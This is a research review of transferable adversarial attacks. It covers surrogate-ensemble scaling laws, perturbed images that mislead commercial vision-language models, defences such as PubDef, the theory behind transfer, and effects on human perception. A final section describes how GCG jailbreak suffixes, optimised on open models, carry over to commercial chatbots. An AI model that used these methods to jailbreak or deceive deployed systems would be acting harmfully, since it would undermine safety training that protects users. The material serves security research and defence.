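Researchers are still looking for better ways to diversify ensembles. *Learning from Peers* (2025) describes a method that gives each member information about the others' weaknesses to make their internal representations differ. *AdROD* (2026) uses one network to generate the weights of several object detectors for self-driving cars. Varying the weights alone wasn't enough to stop attacks from transferring, so the system also randomly transforms each detector's input.

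*CEAR* (2026) reports a clear improvement over other ensembles. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.03, attacks succeeded 46% of the time against CEAR, 60% against SWEEN, another ensemble, and 97% against randomised smoothing, which averages predictions over noisy copies of the input. But each attack targeted only one member of the ensemble. If the success rate counts every image, CEAR kept 54% accuracy under these attacks, while a single adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept 52% under direct attack in Dbouk and Shanbhag's tests. The result therefore doesn't show that CEAR outperforms a single robust model when the attacker targets every member.

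The single models that an ensemble must beat are also improving. Four robust classifiers in *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) kept between 58% and 71% accuracy under AutoAttack in two of the paper's test settings, though only about 10% in a third. These figures aren't directly comparable with CEAR's, but they suggest that a new ensemble has to beat a higher accuracy than the 46 to 52% that small networks kept in the ARC experiments.

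The highest recent robust accuracy for a randomised defence comes from a method that isn't an ensemble of models. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.6% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with an earlier best of 71.3% for random defences on the same test. It used AutoAttack's version for random defences, with each gradient averaged over 20 draws. Zhang and colleagues needed up to 100 draws and changes specific to the defence to bring "Ensemble everything everywhere" down from 62% to 11%. The new figure may also fall once someone designs an attack for this method.

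## Does attacking more models raise success against one never attacked?

Attacking more surrogate models usually raises success on a held-out target, but with diminishing returns. In the largest experiment so far, success rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the number of surrogates doubled. The choice of surrogates can matter as much as their number. A target trained against attacks from public models is also much harder to fool.

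### Attacks built on up to 64 surrogates

The 2016 experiments on five ImageNet networks used at most four surrogates. *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Liu et al.), which also measured gradient conflict, used up to 64. The researchers drew their surrogates from 64 public ImageNet classifiers and held out seven others for testing. They optimised perturbations of 100 images toward five target labels (cat, car, ship, deer and bird), using T surrogates, with T from 1 to 64, and a budget of 8/255. They counted how often each held-out classifier gave the chosen label.

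The 64 surrogate models come from 26 architecture families, but three families supply 21 of them: eight RegNets, seven VGGs and six EfficientNets. Eleven of the 64 are transformers or transformer-convolutional hybrids. None were adversarially trained.

To limit gradient conflict, the researchers combined CWA with a method that randomly alters the image's frequency components. For each surrogate, the attack makes several altered copies, averages their gradients, and then takes CWA's small step against that surrogate.

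Success on the held-out models followed a simple formula:

ASR ≈ α log T + C

ASR is the attack success rate, C is the fitted rate with one surrogate, since log 1 = 0, and α sets how fast success grows. The equation gives a straight line when T is plotted on a logarithmic scale, so Liu and colleagues call it a log-linear scaling law.

The same pattern held on adversarially trained classifiers and on DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, before classifying the result. It also held for untargeted attacks on three held-out models, at a budget reduced to 2/255 because success with a larger budget quickly reached 100% and left no trend to measure. The law that success rises with log T is an empirical fit. The paper's convergence theorem predicts only that the attack approaches a limit as T grows.

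### What does one doubling buy?

In an invented example, an attack succeeds 10% of the time with one surrogate, and each doubling of the number of surrogates adds 12 percentage points. The second surrogate adds 12 points, but the next 12 points take two more surrogates, and going from 70% to 82% takes 32 more, from 32 to 64. The fifth surrogate adds 3.9 points and the 65th adds 0.27.

If every step uses every surrogate, raising success from 10% to 46% multiplies the computation by eight, and raising it from 46% to 82% multiplies it by eight again. The random draws that Yang and colleagues used would avoid much of this increase, but their collection had only 20 models.

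The table extends the example and compares the straight line with an S-shaped curve that matches it at 1 and 64 surrogates. On the curve, each doubling of the number of surrogates multiplies the odds of success (successes divided by failures) by 1.86.

| Surrogates (T) | Straight line | S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 22% | 17% |
| 4 | 34% | 28% |
| 8 | 46% | 42% |
| 16 | 58% | 57% |
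| 32 | 70% | 71% |
| 64 | 82% | 82% |
| 128 | 94% | 89% |
| 256 | 106% | 94% |

The straight line reaches 106% at 256 surrogates. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so any trend that rises linearly with log T must eventually flatten.

### How good is the evidence for a straight line?

Up to 64 surrogates, the line and the curve in the table differ by at most about 6 percentage points. The fit that Liu and colleagues report isn't precise enough to distinguish them. Its mean squared error, with success measured from 0 to 1, ranges from 0.0023 for "bird" to 0.0040 for "cat" and "car". The square roots are 0.048 and 0.063, so measured success rates typically lie 5 to 6 points from the line.

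Some of that scatter must come from the small sample. With 100 images, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, although using the same images at every T would cancel part of that error. The data show that success keeps rising with diminishing returns, but they cover only six doublings, from 1 to 64 surrogates, and a curve that flattens gently would fit about as well as a logarithm.

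Success can stop growing logarithmically with fairly few surrogates. When Yang and colleagues went from 4 surrogates to 20, success rose from 72.6% to 93.2%, or about 9 points per doubling. At that rate, it would reach 100% with 34 surrogates. An attack that starts near zero may therefore follow a logarithmic law for longer than one that starts with a high success rate.

The slope α also depends on the optimiser, as the slower growth with MI-FGSM showed, and on the target label, the budget and the models. An attacker therefore can't use α from one experiment to predict how many surrogates another attack will need.

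The law also does not cover how often one attack succeeds on several models at once, because Liu and colleagues measure success on each held-out model separately and, in some comparisons, average it over the models.

No study published by late 2026 appears to have repeated the whole experiment from 1 to 64 surrogates. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues can't show how success changes with the number of surrogates, because its ensemble tests always use four.

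### Twelve image encoders against commercial models

Commercial vision-language models answer in sentences and don't reveal their gradients, so Liu and colleagues attacked them through a different kind of surrogate, the image encoders of 12 public CLIP-type models. CLIP models turn images and captions into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and place matching images and captions close together. The researchers searched for a small perturbation that, on average across the encoders, moved an image's embedding towards that of a picture of the target object.

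They tested the images on six commercial models and three open ones. Each model described each image, and a GPT-4 assistant judged the descriptions. Under the stricter of two scoring rules, a description had to identify the target object without mentioning noise, poor quality or alteration. Under this rule, success again rose with the number of encoders at a budget of 8/255, and exceeded 30% for most targets. But the number of encoders doubles fewer than four times between one and 12, so this is a weaker test of the law than the one on classifiers.

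The paper's June 2025 abstract reported a success rate of over 90% on GPT-4o, but the latest abstract, from the December 2025 revision, reports over 80%. The latest abstract also describes Claude 3.5 Sonnet as exceptionally resilient. The next table comes from an earlier version and shows averages over the five target objects. It uses the looser scoring rule, under which the description only had to mention the target.

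| Model | Average at 8/255 | Average at 16/255 | "Car" at 16/255 | "Cat" at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47% | 86% | 52% | 99% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38% | 73% | 42% | 91% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32% | 78% | 50% | 92% |
| Hunyuan-Vision | 47% | 84% | 53% | 95% |
| Qwen-VL Plus | 58% | 86% | 54% | 98% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 38% | 79% | 48% | 88% |
| Pixtral Large | 39% | 78% | 49% | 88% |
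| DeepSeek-VL 7B | 44% | 84% | 52% | 96% |

Claude was the hardest model to fool at the larger budget, though not by much in this version. The target object mattered more than the model. Every model mentioned a cat at least 88% of the time, and none mentioned a car more than 55% of the time.

Doubling the budget added between 29 and 46 points. In the invented example above, the number of surrogates would have to double two to four times to add as much. An attacker who can tolerate a more visible change may therefore gain more from a larger budget than from more models.

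If all nine models were tested on the same images, the individual rates also limit how many images could have fooled all nine. For "cat" at 16/255, the failure rates add up to 54%, so between 46% and 88% of the images did. For "car", between 0% and 42% did.

Later attacks have done better on newer models mainly because their methods changed. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that perturbations that had failed on commercial models lacked recognisable details of the target. The paper's attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

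Attacks of this type compare small crops of the altered image with crops of a target picture. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) found that the gradients from different crops were nearly perpendicular, even on a single surrogate. Averaging over more crops therefore helps for much the same reason as averaging over more models. This and several other changes raised success on Claude 4.0 from 8% to 30%, on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 83% to 97%, and on GPT-5 from 98% to 100%. The set of surrogates also changed, so the improvement can't be attributed to the optimiser alone.

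The average success rate across these three targets rose from 63% to 76%, but it hides most of the difference between them. At most 30% of images can have fooled all three. Almost every image fooled the two models other than Claude, so joint success depends almost entirely on success against Claude. If the researchers used the same images for each model, the joint rate was at least 27%.

### Does the choice of surrogates matter more than their number?

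The seven classifiers that Liu and colleagues held out do the same task as the surrogates. In *TransferBench*, Brau, Pintor and colleagues (2025) tested surrogates that resemble the target less. They studied attacks that optimise an image on several surrogates, query the target, and use its outputs to reweight the surrogates. Of the eight published attacks they reviewed, six used three or four surrogates, one used ten and one used 20.

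The benchmark has 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The surrogates come from the target's own family of designs in some settings and from different families in others. Some targets also have defences.

Success depended mostly on which surrogates the attacker had. It was high when the surrogates came from the target's family and fell sharply when they came from other families. The published attacks did worse than simple baselines in every scenario, and no method solved the problem of attacking robust targets.

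Using the target's answers to adjust the surrogates' weights never beat weighting them equally. An attacker did better by keeping the weights equal and querying the target only to check whether an attempt had worked. Earlier evaluations may have credited the weighting with gains that came from similar surrogates or from having several tries.

These results suggest that success might also rise with T because a larger set of surrogates is more likely to include a close relative of the target. Suppose that eight of 64 surrogates are close relatives and that an attacker picks surrogates at random. The chance of picking at least one relative is 13% with one surrogate, 42% with four, 68% with eight, and 91% with 16. Success could then grow with each doubling even if unrelated surrogates contributed little. To measure how much of the growth has this cause, researchers would need to repeat the experiment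 without the target's relatives.

How the surrogates were trained also matters. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) compares ordinary and defended surrogates, using nine attacks and 68 defended CIFAR-10 models. Against ordinary targets, an ordinary surrogate reduced accuracy by 49 points more than the best defended surrogate did. Against defended targets, even the weakest defended surrogate reduced accuracy by an average of 4.6 points more than the ordinary one did. This advantage was much larger for the attacks that worked best on defended targets.

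A defended surrogate's robustness didn't predict how well its adversarial examples transferred, so choosing the most robust model isn't a reliable rule. An attacker who doesn't know whether the target has a defence has good reason to include both defended and undefended surrogates. But a plain average across them can let the more numerous kind dominate, as it did in the CWA experiments.

The surrogates also don't have to be separate models. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model's Training* (2025) describes an attack that uses copies of one network saved at different points in its training. On ImageNet and CIFAR-10, attacks using the best of these copies transferred better than attacks using the ensembles of separately trained models in the comparison. The paper's explanation is that earlier copies are less closely fitted to the training data and depend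 more on features that other models share. Sixty-four fully trained networks may therefore provide less useful variety than one would expect from their number.

### Targets the attacker knows nothing about

In most experiments, the researchers who design an attack also choose the models they test it on. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a NIPS 2017 contest, organised by Google Brain, in which some teams submitted attacks and others submitted the defences those attacks were tested on. The organisers ran every attack on 5,000 secret images, then ran every defence on every altered image. Both sides could practise on 1,000 other images, but attackers couldn't query the defences.

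An attack earned a point each time it fooled a defence on an image, so its score divided by the number of trials is its average transfer success over all the submitted defences. The team that developed MI-FGSM won both the untargeted and targeted attack contests with attacks on ensembles. This is good evidence that such attacks work against defences the attacker has never seen. It doesn't show how much each extra surrogate contributes, because the teams' attacks differed in many other ways.

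The winning defence removed noise from images before classifying them. Kurakin and colleagues note that such defences fail against an attacker who knows about them and has white-box access. So a target can resist transferred attacks without being robust to direct ones.

*RobustBlack* (2024), which tested 14 black-box attacks against leading ImageNet defences, found that the reverse can also happen. Replacing an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with a larger WideResNet-50 reduced the success of AutoAttack, which has white-box access, from 50.5% to 42.9%, but only some of the black-box attacks became less successful. With still larger ConvNeXt and Swin models, AutoAttack's success fell again, but the black-box attacks did no worse.

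One defence in that study, which combined several models, was unusually vulnerable. The researchers suspect this was because one of the models was ordinarily trained, like the surrogates in most black-box attacks. A defender who adds such a model to gain accuracy may give the attacker a target that closely resembles the surrogates.

### A model trained against public surrogates

Defenders can also download the models that attackers use as surrogates. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to resist attacks built on these models. They assume an attacker who can use any public model for the same task and any known attack, but can't train a new surrogate or query the target many times. The defender generates adversarial examples from a few public models in advance and trains the classifier to label them correctly.

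The researchers sorted the public models into four groups by training: ordinary, adversarial under the ℓ∞ norm, adversarial under the ℓ2 norm, and trained to withstand corruptions such as blur. They used one model from each group for CIFAR-10, but only three models for ImageNet because they found few public ones with ℓ2 training. They then combined 24 public models with 11 attack algorithms to make 264 transfer attacks, and scored each defence by its accuracy under the most successful attack.

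| Defence | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, best attack | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 87.6% | 59.6% | – | – |
| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9% | 66.7% | – | – |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef, a single model, did far better than the two ensembles trained for diversity. It also held up well against attacks not used in its training. On CIFAR-10, these 260 attacks reduced its accuracy by only 1.7 points more than the four used in training. On ImageNet, the difference was 7.6 points.

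Sitawarin and colleagues also tried ensemble attacks. They formed three sets of four surrogates, each with one surrogate from every group, averaged the logits, and ran all 11 algorithms on each set. The best of these 33 attacks was weaker than the best attack on a single surrogate, leaving PubDef with 91.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 instead of 88.6%.

This doesn't contradict the log-linear law. An ensemble can do much better than a typical surrogate and still do worse than the best of 24. The single-surrogate attacks also had 264 chances to succeed, against 33 for the ensembles. The four surrogates in each set were trained very differently, so their gradients probably conflicted, and the attacks simply averaged the logits. The researchers left the ensemble attacks AdaEA and CWA for future work.

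The result shows that an ensemble is most useful to an attacker who doesn't know which surrogate is best. An attacker who can identify the best one in advance, or who can try several images and see which works, gains less from combining surrogates.

The number of models also mattered little for defense. Training PubDef against all 24 public models instead of four raised its accuracy under attack by only about one point and lowered its accuracy on unattacked inputs by about one point. Leaving out one of the four groups did much more harm. Accuracy under the best attack fell by 28.5 points without the ℓ2 model and by 31.7 points without the corruption-trained model.

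Similarities between the perturbations help explain this. Perturbations built on different ℓ2-trained models had an average cosine similarity of 0.24, and those built on ℓ∞-trained models averaged 0.23. Similarity between the groups was lower. A defender therefore learns more from a model in a new group than from another model in the same group, and the same is probably true for an attacker choosing surrogates.

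In a smaller test, the team compared PubDef with a defence that picks a model at random. They trained four classifiers, each against a different surrogate. If the defender picks one of these classifiers at random and the attacker picks a surrogate, both choosing optimally, the expected accuracy is 73%. A single classifier trained against all four surrogates kept more than 90% accuracy whichever surrogate the attacker used.

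PubDef no longer protects a model once the attacker has better access to it. A white-box attack reduces its accuracy to zero, and on CIFAR-10 an attack that makes 1,000 queries reduces it to 8.8%. Adding random noise to the inputs raises accuracy under the query attack to 79.8%, but lowers accuracy on unaltered images from 96.1% to 88.9%. A well-funded attacker could also train a private surrogate, perhaps using the target's outputs as labels, and the defender would have no copy of it to train against.

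## Why do more surrogate models help, and what limits the gain?

More surrogate models help because the quirks of individual models partly cancel when the attacker averages over them, leaving a perturbation that exploits weaknesses many models share. The gain shrinks because surrogates also have quirks in common, which averaging doesn't remove. Two published theories support the first point, but neither can predict how well an attack with 64 surrogates will work.

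### Surrogates as training data

The usual explanation compares an attack to training a model, with the surrogates as training data and the held-out model as test data. The attacker lowers the average loss for the target label on the surrogates, hoping that it will also be low on the held-out model, just as a developer lowers a model's average loss on training examples, hoping that it will also be low on new ones.

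An attack that uses too few surrogates can therefore overfit to them, as a model does when trained on too few examples. In an extreme case, images by Schaeffer and colleagues fooled all eight attacked models but no others.

Developers often enlarge a small training set by cropping or distorting its images, and attackers can similarly optimise over altered views of an image. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) describes an attack on vision-language models that uses three surrogates. Using ten altered views instead of three raised average success from 71.7% to 81.4% without adding models. With a single surrogate, success fell to 60.0%, still above the 46.2% that a rival method reached with three.

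### A theorem about convergence

Liu and colleagues, who ran the attacks with up to 64 surrogates, turned the analogy into a theorem. They assume that the surrogates are independent random draws from a large population of models. Let x* be the image within the budget that minimises the expected loss over the whole population, and x̂ the image that minimises the average loss over T surrogates. As T grows,

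√T · (x̂ − x*) → N(0, H⁻¹CH⁻¹).

The right-hand side is a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance H⁻¹CH⁻¹. H is the Hessian of the expected loss at x*, and C is the covariance of the models' gradients there. The proof has four steps:

1. At x*, the gradient averaged over the whole population is zero.
2. The average over only T models misses zero by a random amount, which shrinks as 1/√T.
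3. The attack moves the image away from x* until the surrogates' average gradient is zero, so the distance it moves also shrinks as 1/√T.
4. The expected loss is flat at x* and rises with the square of the distance, so the extra loss shrinks as 1/T.

With four times as many surrogates, the attack ends up half as far from the best image, with a quarter of the extra loss.

For the usual loss, −log p, the paper sets C equal to H. The extra loss then averages D/(2T), where D is the number of values the attacker can change. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image has D = 150,528, so with 64 surrogates the formula gives an extra loss of 1,176. The losses in the experiments ranged from about 0 to 10, and the formula's value falls below 10 only with more than 7,500 surrogates.

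The theorem therefore can't explain the measured rise in success from 1 to 64 surrogates, because it describes what happens as T goes to infinity, and 64 models are very few for fitting 150,528 values. Liu and colleagues treat it only as a sign that attacks converge. They note that their public ImageNet models aren't strictly independent draws and that the theorem isn't directly related to their measurements.

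Two other assumptions are doubtful. The proof sets the gradient to zero at the best image, which ignores the perturbation budget. When the budget stops a pixel value from changing further, the gradient for that value can still be nonzero. Such values may stay at the limit whichever surrogates the attacker uses, which would leave far fewer than 150,528 values free to overfit.

The assumption that C equals H comes from standard statistics, where it holds if the labels occur with the probabilities that the model predicts, but an attacker always uses the same target label. For a linear two-class model that gives the target probability p, the squared gradient is proportional to (1 − p)² and the curvature to p(1 − p), so the two match only at p = 50%. If every model gave the target 90%, C would be a ninth of H, but the formula would still give an extra loss of 131.

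### Transferability error

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, developed a second theory, for untargeted attacks. They measure how far an attack falls short of the best possible one. Let L(x) be the expected loss of an altered image x over a population of models, and let x* now be the image within the budget that makes this loss as high as possible. The transferability error is

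TE(x) = L(x*) − L(x).

A low transferability error doesn't guarantee a successful attack. If no perturbation within the budget transfers well, even the best one has a low expected loss, so an attack can have zero transferability error and still fail on most models.

The error is at most twice the largest gap, over all inputs, between the average loss on the surrogates and the expected loss on the population. The attacker chooses x over x* because x does at least as well on the surrogates. If x does worse on the population, the surrogates' average loss must differ from the population's expected loss on at least one of the two images.

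For a squared-error loss, with correct label y equal to +1 or −1, Yao and colleagues split the error into parts:

TE(x) = L(x*) − (f̄(x) − y)² − Var f(x).

Here f̄(x) is the average output of the population's models and Var f(x) is the variance of their outputs. The paper calls the squared term "vulnerability" and the variance "diversity". It concludes that an attacker should choose surrogates that are both strong and diverse.

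The formula is correct, but a higher variance doesn't necessarily mean that the attack fools more models. Suppose the correct label is +1 and a model errs when its output is negative. One attack makes every model output −0.2. Its vulnerability is 1.44 and its diversity, the variance of the outputs, is zero, so the expected loss is 1.44. A second attack makes half the models output +1 and the other half −1.4. The average output is still −0.2, so the vulnerability is still 1.44, but the diversity rises to 1.44 and the expected loss to 2.88. The second attack has the lower transferability error, even though it fools only half of the models and the first fools all of them.

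Yao and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the error. If the surrogates are independent and the loss lies between 0 and β, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

TE ≤ 4R + β · √( (36/T) · ln(4√2/δ) ).

R is a version of Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how easily a family of functions can fit random noise. To calculate it, we give each surrogate a random plus or minus sign and look for an input with a high loss on the plus models and a low loss on the minus models. If such an input exists for almost any pattern of signs, then fooling the surrogates is weak evidence that an input will fool other models. For simple networks with weights of limited size, R is at most a constant divided by √T, so the whole limit shrinks as 1/√T.

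This limit is also too loose to be useful for realistic numbers of surrogates. With 64 surrogates, δ = 5% and losses between 0 and 1, the second term alone is 1.63, although the error can't exceed 1. It takes 171 independent surrogates to bring that term below 1.

Surrogates usually learn the same task from similar data, so assuming they are independent is unrealistic. Yao and colleagues instead measure their dependence with the Hellinger integral, which compares the surrogates' joint distribution with the one they would have if independent. The integral equals 1 for independent models and grows as they become more dependent. Its logarithm appears under the square root in the limit.

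In a simplified example, dependence fixes f of the T surrogates, which adds a term proportional to f/T under the root in the limit. As the attacker adds surrogates, this term goes to zero if f grows more slowly than T, but doesn't shrink if f is a constant share of T. The term is also multiplied by the logarithm of the number of possible weight settings. For a ResNet-18 with 32-bit weights, that logarithm is about 260 million, so even f = 1 would make the limit useless without billions of surrogates. Yao and colleagues note that the true dependence term may be smaller.

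The experiments used 54 small networks, combining six designs with three ways of transforming the training images and three strengths of weight decay, which keeps weights small. The target was a ResNet-18. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, success rose with the number of surrogates, up to 18 in one attack. Diversity contributed little. On CIFAR-10, diversity sometimes fell as the number of models grew, but it was about 100 times smaller than vulnerability.

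The effect of the number of surrogates is hard to isolate in this experiment because the larger sets also contained models more like the target. The first surrogates were fully connected networks, and the ones added later were convolutional, as was the target.

According to the theory, simpler surrogates should also help when an attack overfits. In a test on ImageNet, Yao and colleagues retrained three surrogates with a loss that led to smaller weights. The success rate on the five networks that weren't surrogates rose by an average of 1.3 to 1.9 percentage points, depending on the attack.

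### How many independent models are 64 surrogates worth?

A simple calculation shows how similarity between surrogates limits the gain. Suppose that their gradients have length 1, that every pair has cosine ρ, and that each has cosine b with the target's gradient. Their mean has length √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/T), as before, and its cosine with the target's gradient is b divided by that length. This equals b · √T_eff, where

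T_eff = T / (1 + (T − 1)ρ).

T_eff, the effective number of surrogates, is the number of surrogates with perpendicular gradients that would improve the attack's direction as much as the actual surrogates do. It cannot exceed 1/ρ. The smallest and largest values of ρ in the next table are close to measurements given earlier.

| Surrogates (T) | ρ = 0.006 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.185 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
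| 16 | 14.7 | 9.1 | 4.2 |
| 64 | 46.4 | 15.4 | 5.1 |
| Limit as T grows | 167 | 20 | 5.4 |

Sixty-four surrogates may therefore be equivalent to anywhere from 5 to 46 independent ones. For the ensemble with ρ = 0.185 and b = 0.024, averaging 4 surrogates would raise the cosine with the target's gradient to 0.038 and averaging 64 to 0.054, but no number of surrogates would raise it above 0.056. These figures describe gradients at a single point, and an attack can go much further over many steps.

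The calculation also suggests why success might look like a straight line against log T. With ρ = 0.05, each doubling from 1 to 64 surrogates adds a fairly steady 0.38 to 0.59 to √T_eff, but the next two doublings add only 0.25 and 0.14. If success roughly follows the cosine with the target's gradient, a logarithmic trend up to 64 models could flatten soon afterwards. This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured ρ for the full set of 64.

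How much surrogates help depends on their similarity to the target (b) as well as to each other (ρ). As T grows, the cosine with the target's gradient approaches b/√ρ. Suppose the target's close relatives have ρ = 0.3 and b = 0.3, while a more varied set has ρ = 0.01 and b = 0.02. The limit is 0.55 for the relatives and 0.2 for the varied set. This is consistent with *TransferBench*, which found that attacks did best with surrogates from the target's own family.

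*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) proposes choosing surrogates by gradient similarity alone. The method starts with the two least similar object detectors in a collection, then repeatedly adds the one least similar to those already chosen. This tends to raise T_eff but doesn't account for b, so a badly trained detector with nearly random gradients would rank highly.

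An attacker needs fewer surrogates if the possible targets fall into a few families. *RAPID* (2026) describes a similar situation in a defence that alters an image generator's output so that anyone who trains a copy on it gets a worse model. Protection built on one surrogate transferred poorly to distant families, but an ensemble worked better. Image generators often share a few designs for the component that compresses images, so one representative of each design can cover most generators.

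### Perturbations that look like the target

As attackers add surrogates, the perturbations start to look like the target class. Liu and colleagues show this in pictures of perturbations from ensembles of increasing size. When they attacked all 64 classifiers with a perturbation limit of 64/255, eight times their usual one, the altered images contained recognisable cat fur, vehicle tyres, ships' cargo, deer antlers and birds' feathers.

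Averaging would produce this effect if the models all associate fur with cats but have different quirks, because the quirks would partly cancel and the fur would remain. However, the evidence is a selection of pictures, and Liu and colleagues didn't measure the resemblance or ask people to rate it.

### Effects on people

If these perturbations contain real features of the target class, they might also influence people. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) tested this with images built to fool ten ImageNet networks, each with an added first layer that blurred the image roughly as the eye does. The perturbation limit in the main test was 32/255, which made the changes visible but left the object recognisable.

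Thirty-eight people saw each image for about 63 milliseconds and then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". They made more mistakes on the altered images than on the originals. Their error rate was also about 4 to 9 percentage points higher than on control images, which had the same perturbation turned upside down to check whether any such noise makes an image harder to read.

In another test, neither label was correct. For example, people might see a picture of an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the targeted label more often than chance for all three pairs of animal or vegetable labels, so the perturbation did more than blur the picture.

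The same images fooled two held-out networks between 57% and 89% of the time. For the main test, Elsayed and colleagues kept only images that fooled all ten surrogates, so the perfect success rate on those surrogates doesn't measure joint success. They didn't vary the number of networks in the tests on people, but they altered one picture of a cat using ensembles of one to ten networks, and it looked less like a dog as the ensemble shrank. They suspected that using an ensemble was important for influencing people, but a single picture is weak evidence for this.

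In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues used smaller perturbations and gave people unlimited time. They attacked six networks at budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same picture, each perturbed towards a different class. In some trials they chose the version that looked more like one class, and in others the version that looked more like the other class. A preference for the clearer or more distorted image couldn't explain correct answers to both questions.

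Even with a perturbation budget of 2/255, people chose the version that matched the perturbation 52% of the time, reliably more than the 50% expected by chance. A held-out network did so 85.3% of the time. The effect on people grew with the budget but remained small.

Veerabadran and colleagues then compared perturbations from convolutional networks with perturbations from transformers. Both influenced people, although only convolutional networks were modelled on the visual system. In direct comparisons, people more often thought the transformer's version looked like the target. The transformer's perturbations contained more edges, and people tended to prefer versions with stronger edges. The researchers conclude that people and networks respond to some of the same subtle patterns in natural images, and that the details of a network's design matter less.

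Earlier studies disagreed about whether people can anticipate how networks label adversarial images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people often could, even for some images that looked like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) found that agreement between people and networks was weak, and fell to near chance once the experiments controlled for the choice of images and answers. People seldom agreed with the networks even on images that several networks confidently labelled the same way. This shows that several networks can share a response that people lack. It doesn't contradict the experiments with small perturbations of photographs, because many of these images were artificial patterns.

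The 2/255 experiment supports the same conclusion. The perturbation moved a held-out network 35 points from chance and people only 2 points, so most of what transfers between networks seems to depend on features that people hardly use. Adding networks trained on similar photographs would strengthen these features along with the ones people recognise. An attack may therefore transfer less well to a target that learned from different data, however many such surrogates the attacker adds. When Liu and colleagues tested images from their classifier ensembles on three open vision-language models, success still rose with T, but these models were harder to fool than classifiers. They were also scored by the stricter of the paper's two rules, which may explain part of the difference.

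## Do attacks on several language or vision-language models carry over to others?

Text attacks built on a few language models often work on other models, but not reliably. Building them on more models has helped against only some targets. Images meant to draw harmful answers from vision-language models carry over much less often. Newer image attacks do better, but not because they use more surrogate models.

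### One suffix for two models or four

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) searched for a single 20-token suffix that would make a model comply with any harmful request before it. Tokens can't change by small amounts, so their method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to choose candidate replacement tokens, tests a batch of them and keeps the best. To attack several models, it combines their losses and gradients.

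"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" optimised two suffixes against two sizes of the open model Vicuna, and a third against those two plus two sizes of another open model, Guanaco. It then tested the suffixes on five commercial models with 388 requests.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.0% |
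| Two models, better of two suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% | 20.6% |
| Four models, one suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% | 30.4% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% | 49.9% |

Going from two models to four raised average success by about 10 points. More than two thirds of that gain came from Claude 1, and success on GPT-4 fell. With only three suffixes behind the comparison, chance could explain much of the difference, although the two-model attack had the advantage of two attempts. Trying the three suffixes and a combination of them in turn added another 20 points. (The PaLM 2 figures are generous, because an attack counted as successful if any of eight sampled answers complied.)

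The four-model suffix also overfitted. Its success on commercial models rose during the first half of the optimisation and then declined, while the loss on the attacked models levelled off.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the attack with one Vicuna model, with two, and with the same set of four. They made three suffixes for each set and tested them on 13 open models. They measured how much the suffixes changed each model's rate of harmful answers, using another language model to judge the answers instead of searching for stock refusal phrases.

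None of the three sets produced suffixes that transferred consistently. Some worked on MPT-7B or Guanaco-7B, but the average gain was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling. These three models all had safety training based on preferences between answers. Models that had only learned to imitate safe answers were much easier to attack.

Using the resistant models as surrogates didn't help either. Meade and colleagues optimised three suffixes against two sizes of Llama 2 together. Two of the three drew no harmful answers from either model, so those runs produced no working attack to transfer.

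The two papers are compatible. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4, and they don't rule out transferable suffixes for the resistant models. Vicuna was trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT, so GPT-3.5 may have been unusually similar to the surrogates. In these experiments, the target's safety training mattered more than whether the attacker used one, two or four models.

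An attack can fail even on a slightly modified version of the model it was built on. *Snare* (2026) tested suffixes built on open models against versions of the same models that had received a small amount of extra training as a defence. The suffixes had high success rates on the original models but never succeeded on the defended versions. Transfer to models of other designs depended on which model the suffixes were built on, and those built on LLaMA-3-8B transferred best.

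### Attacks found by people

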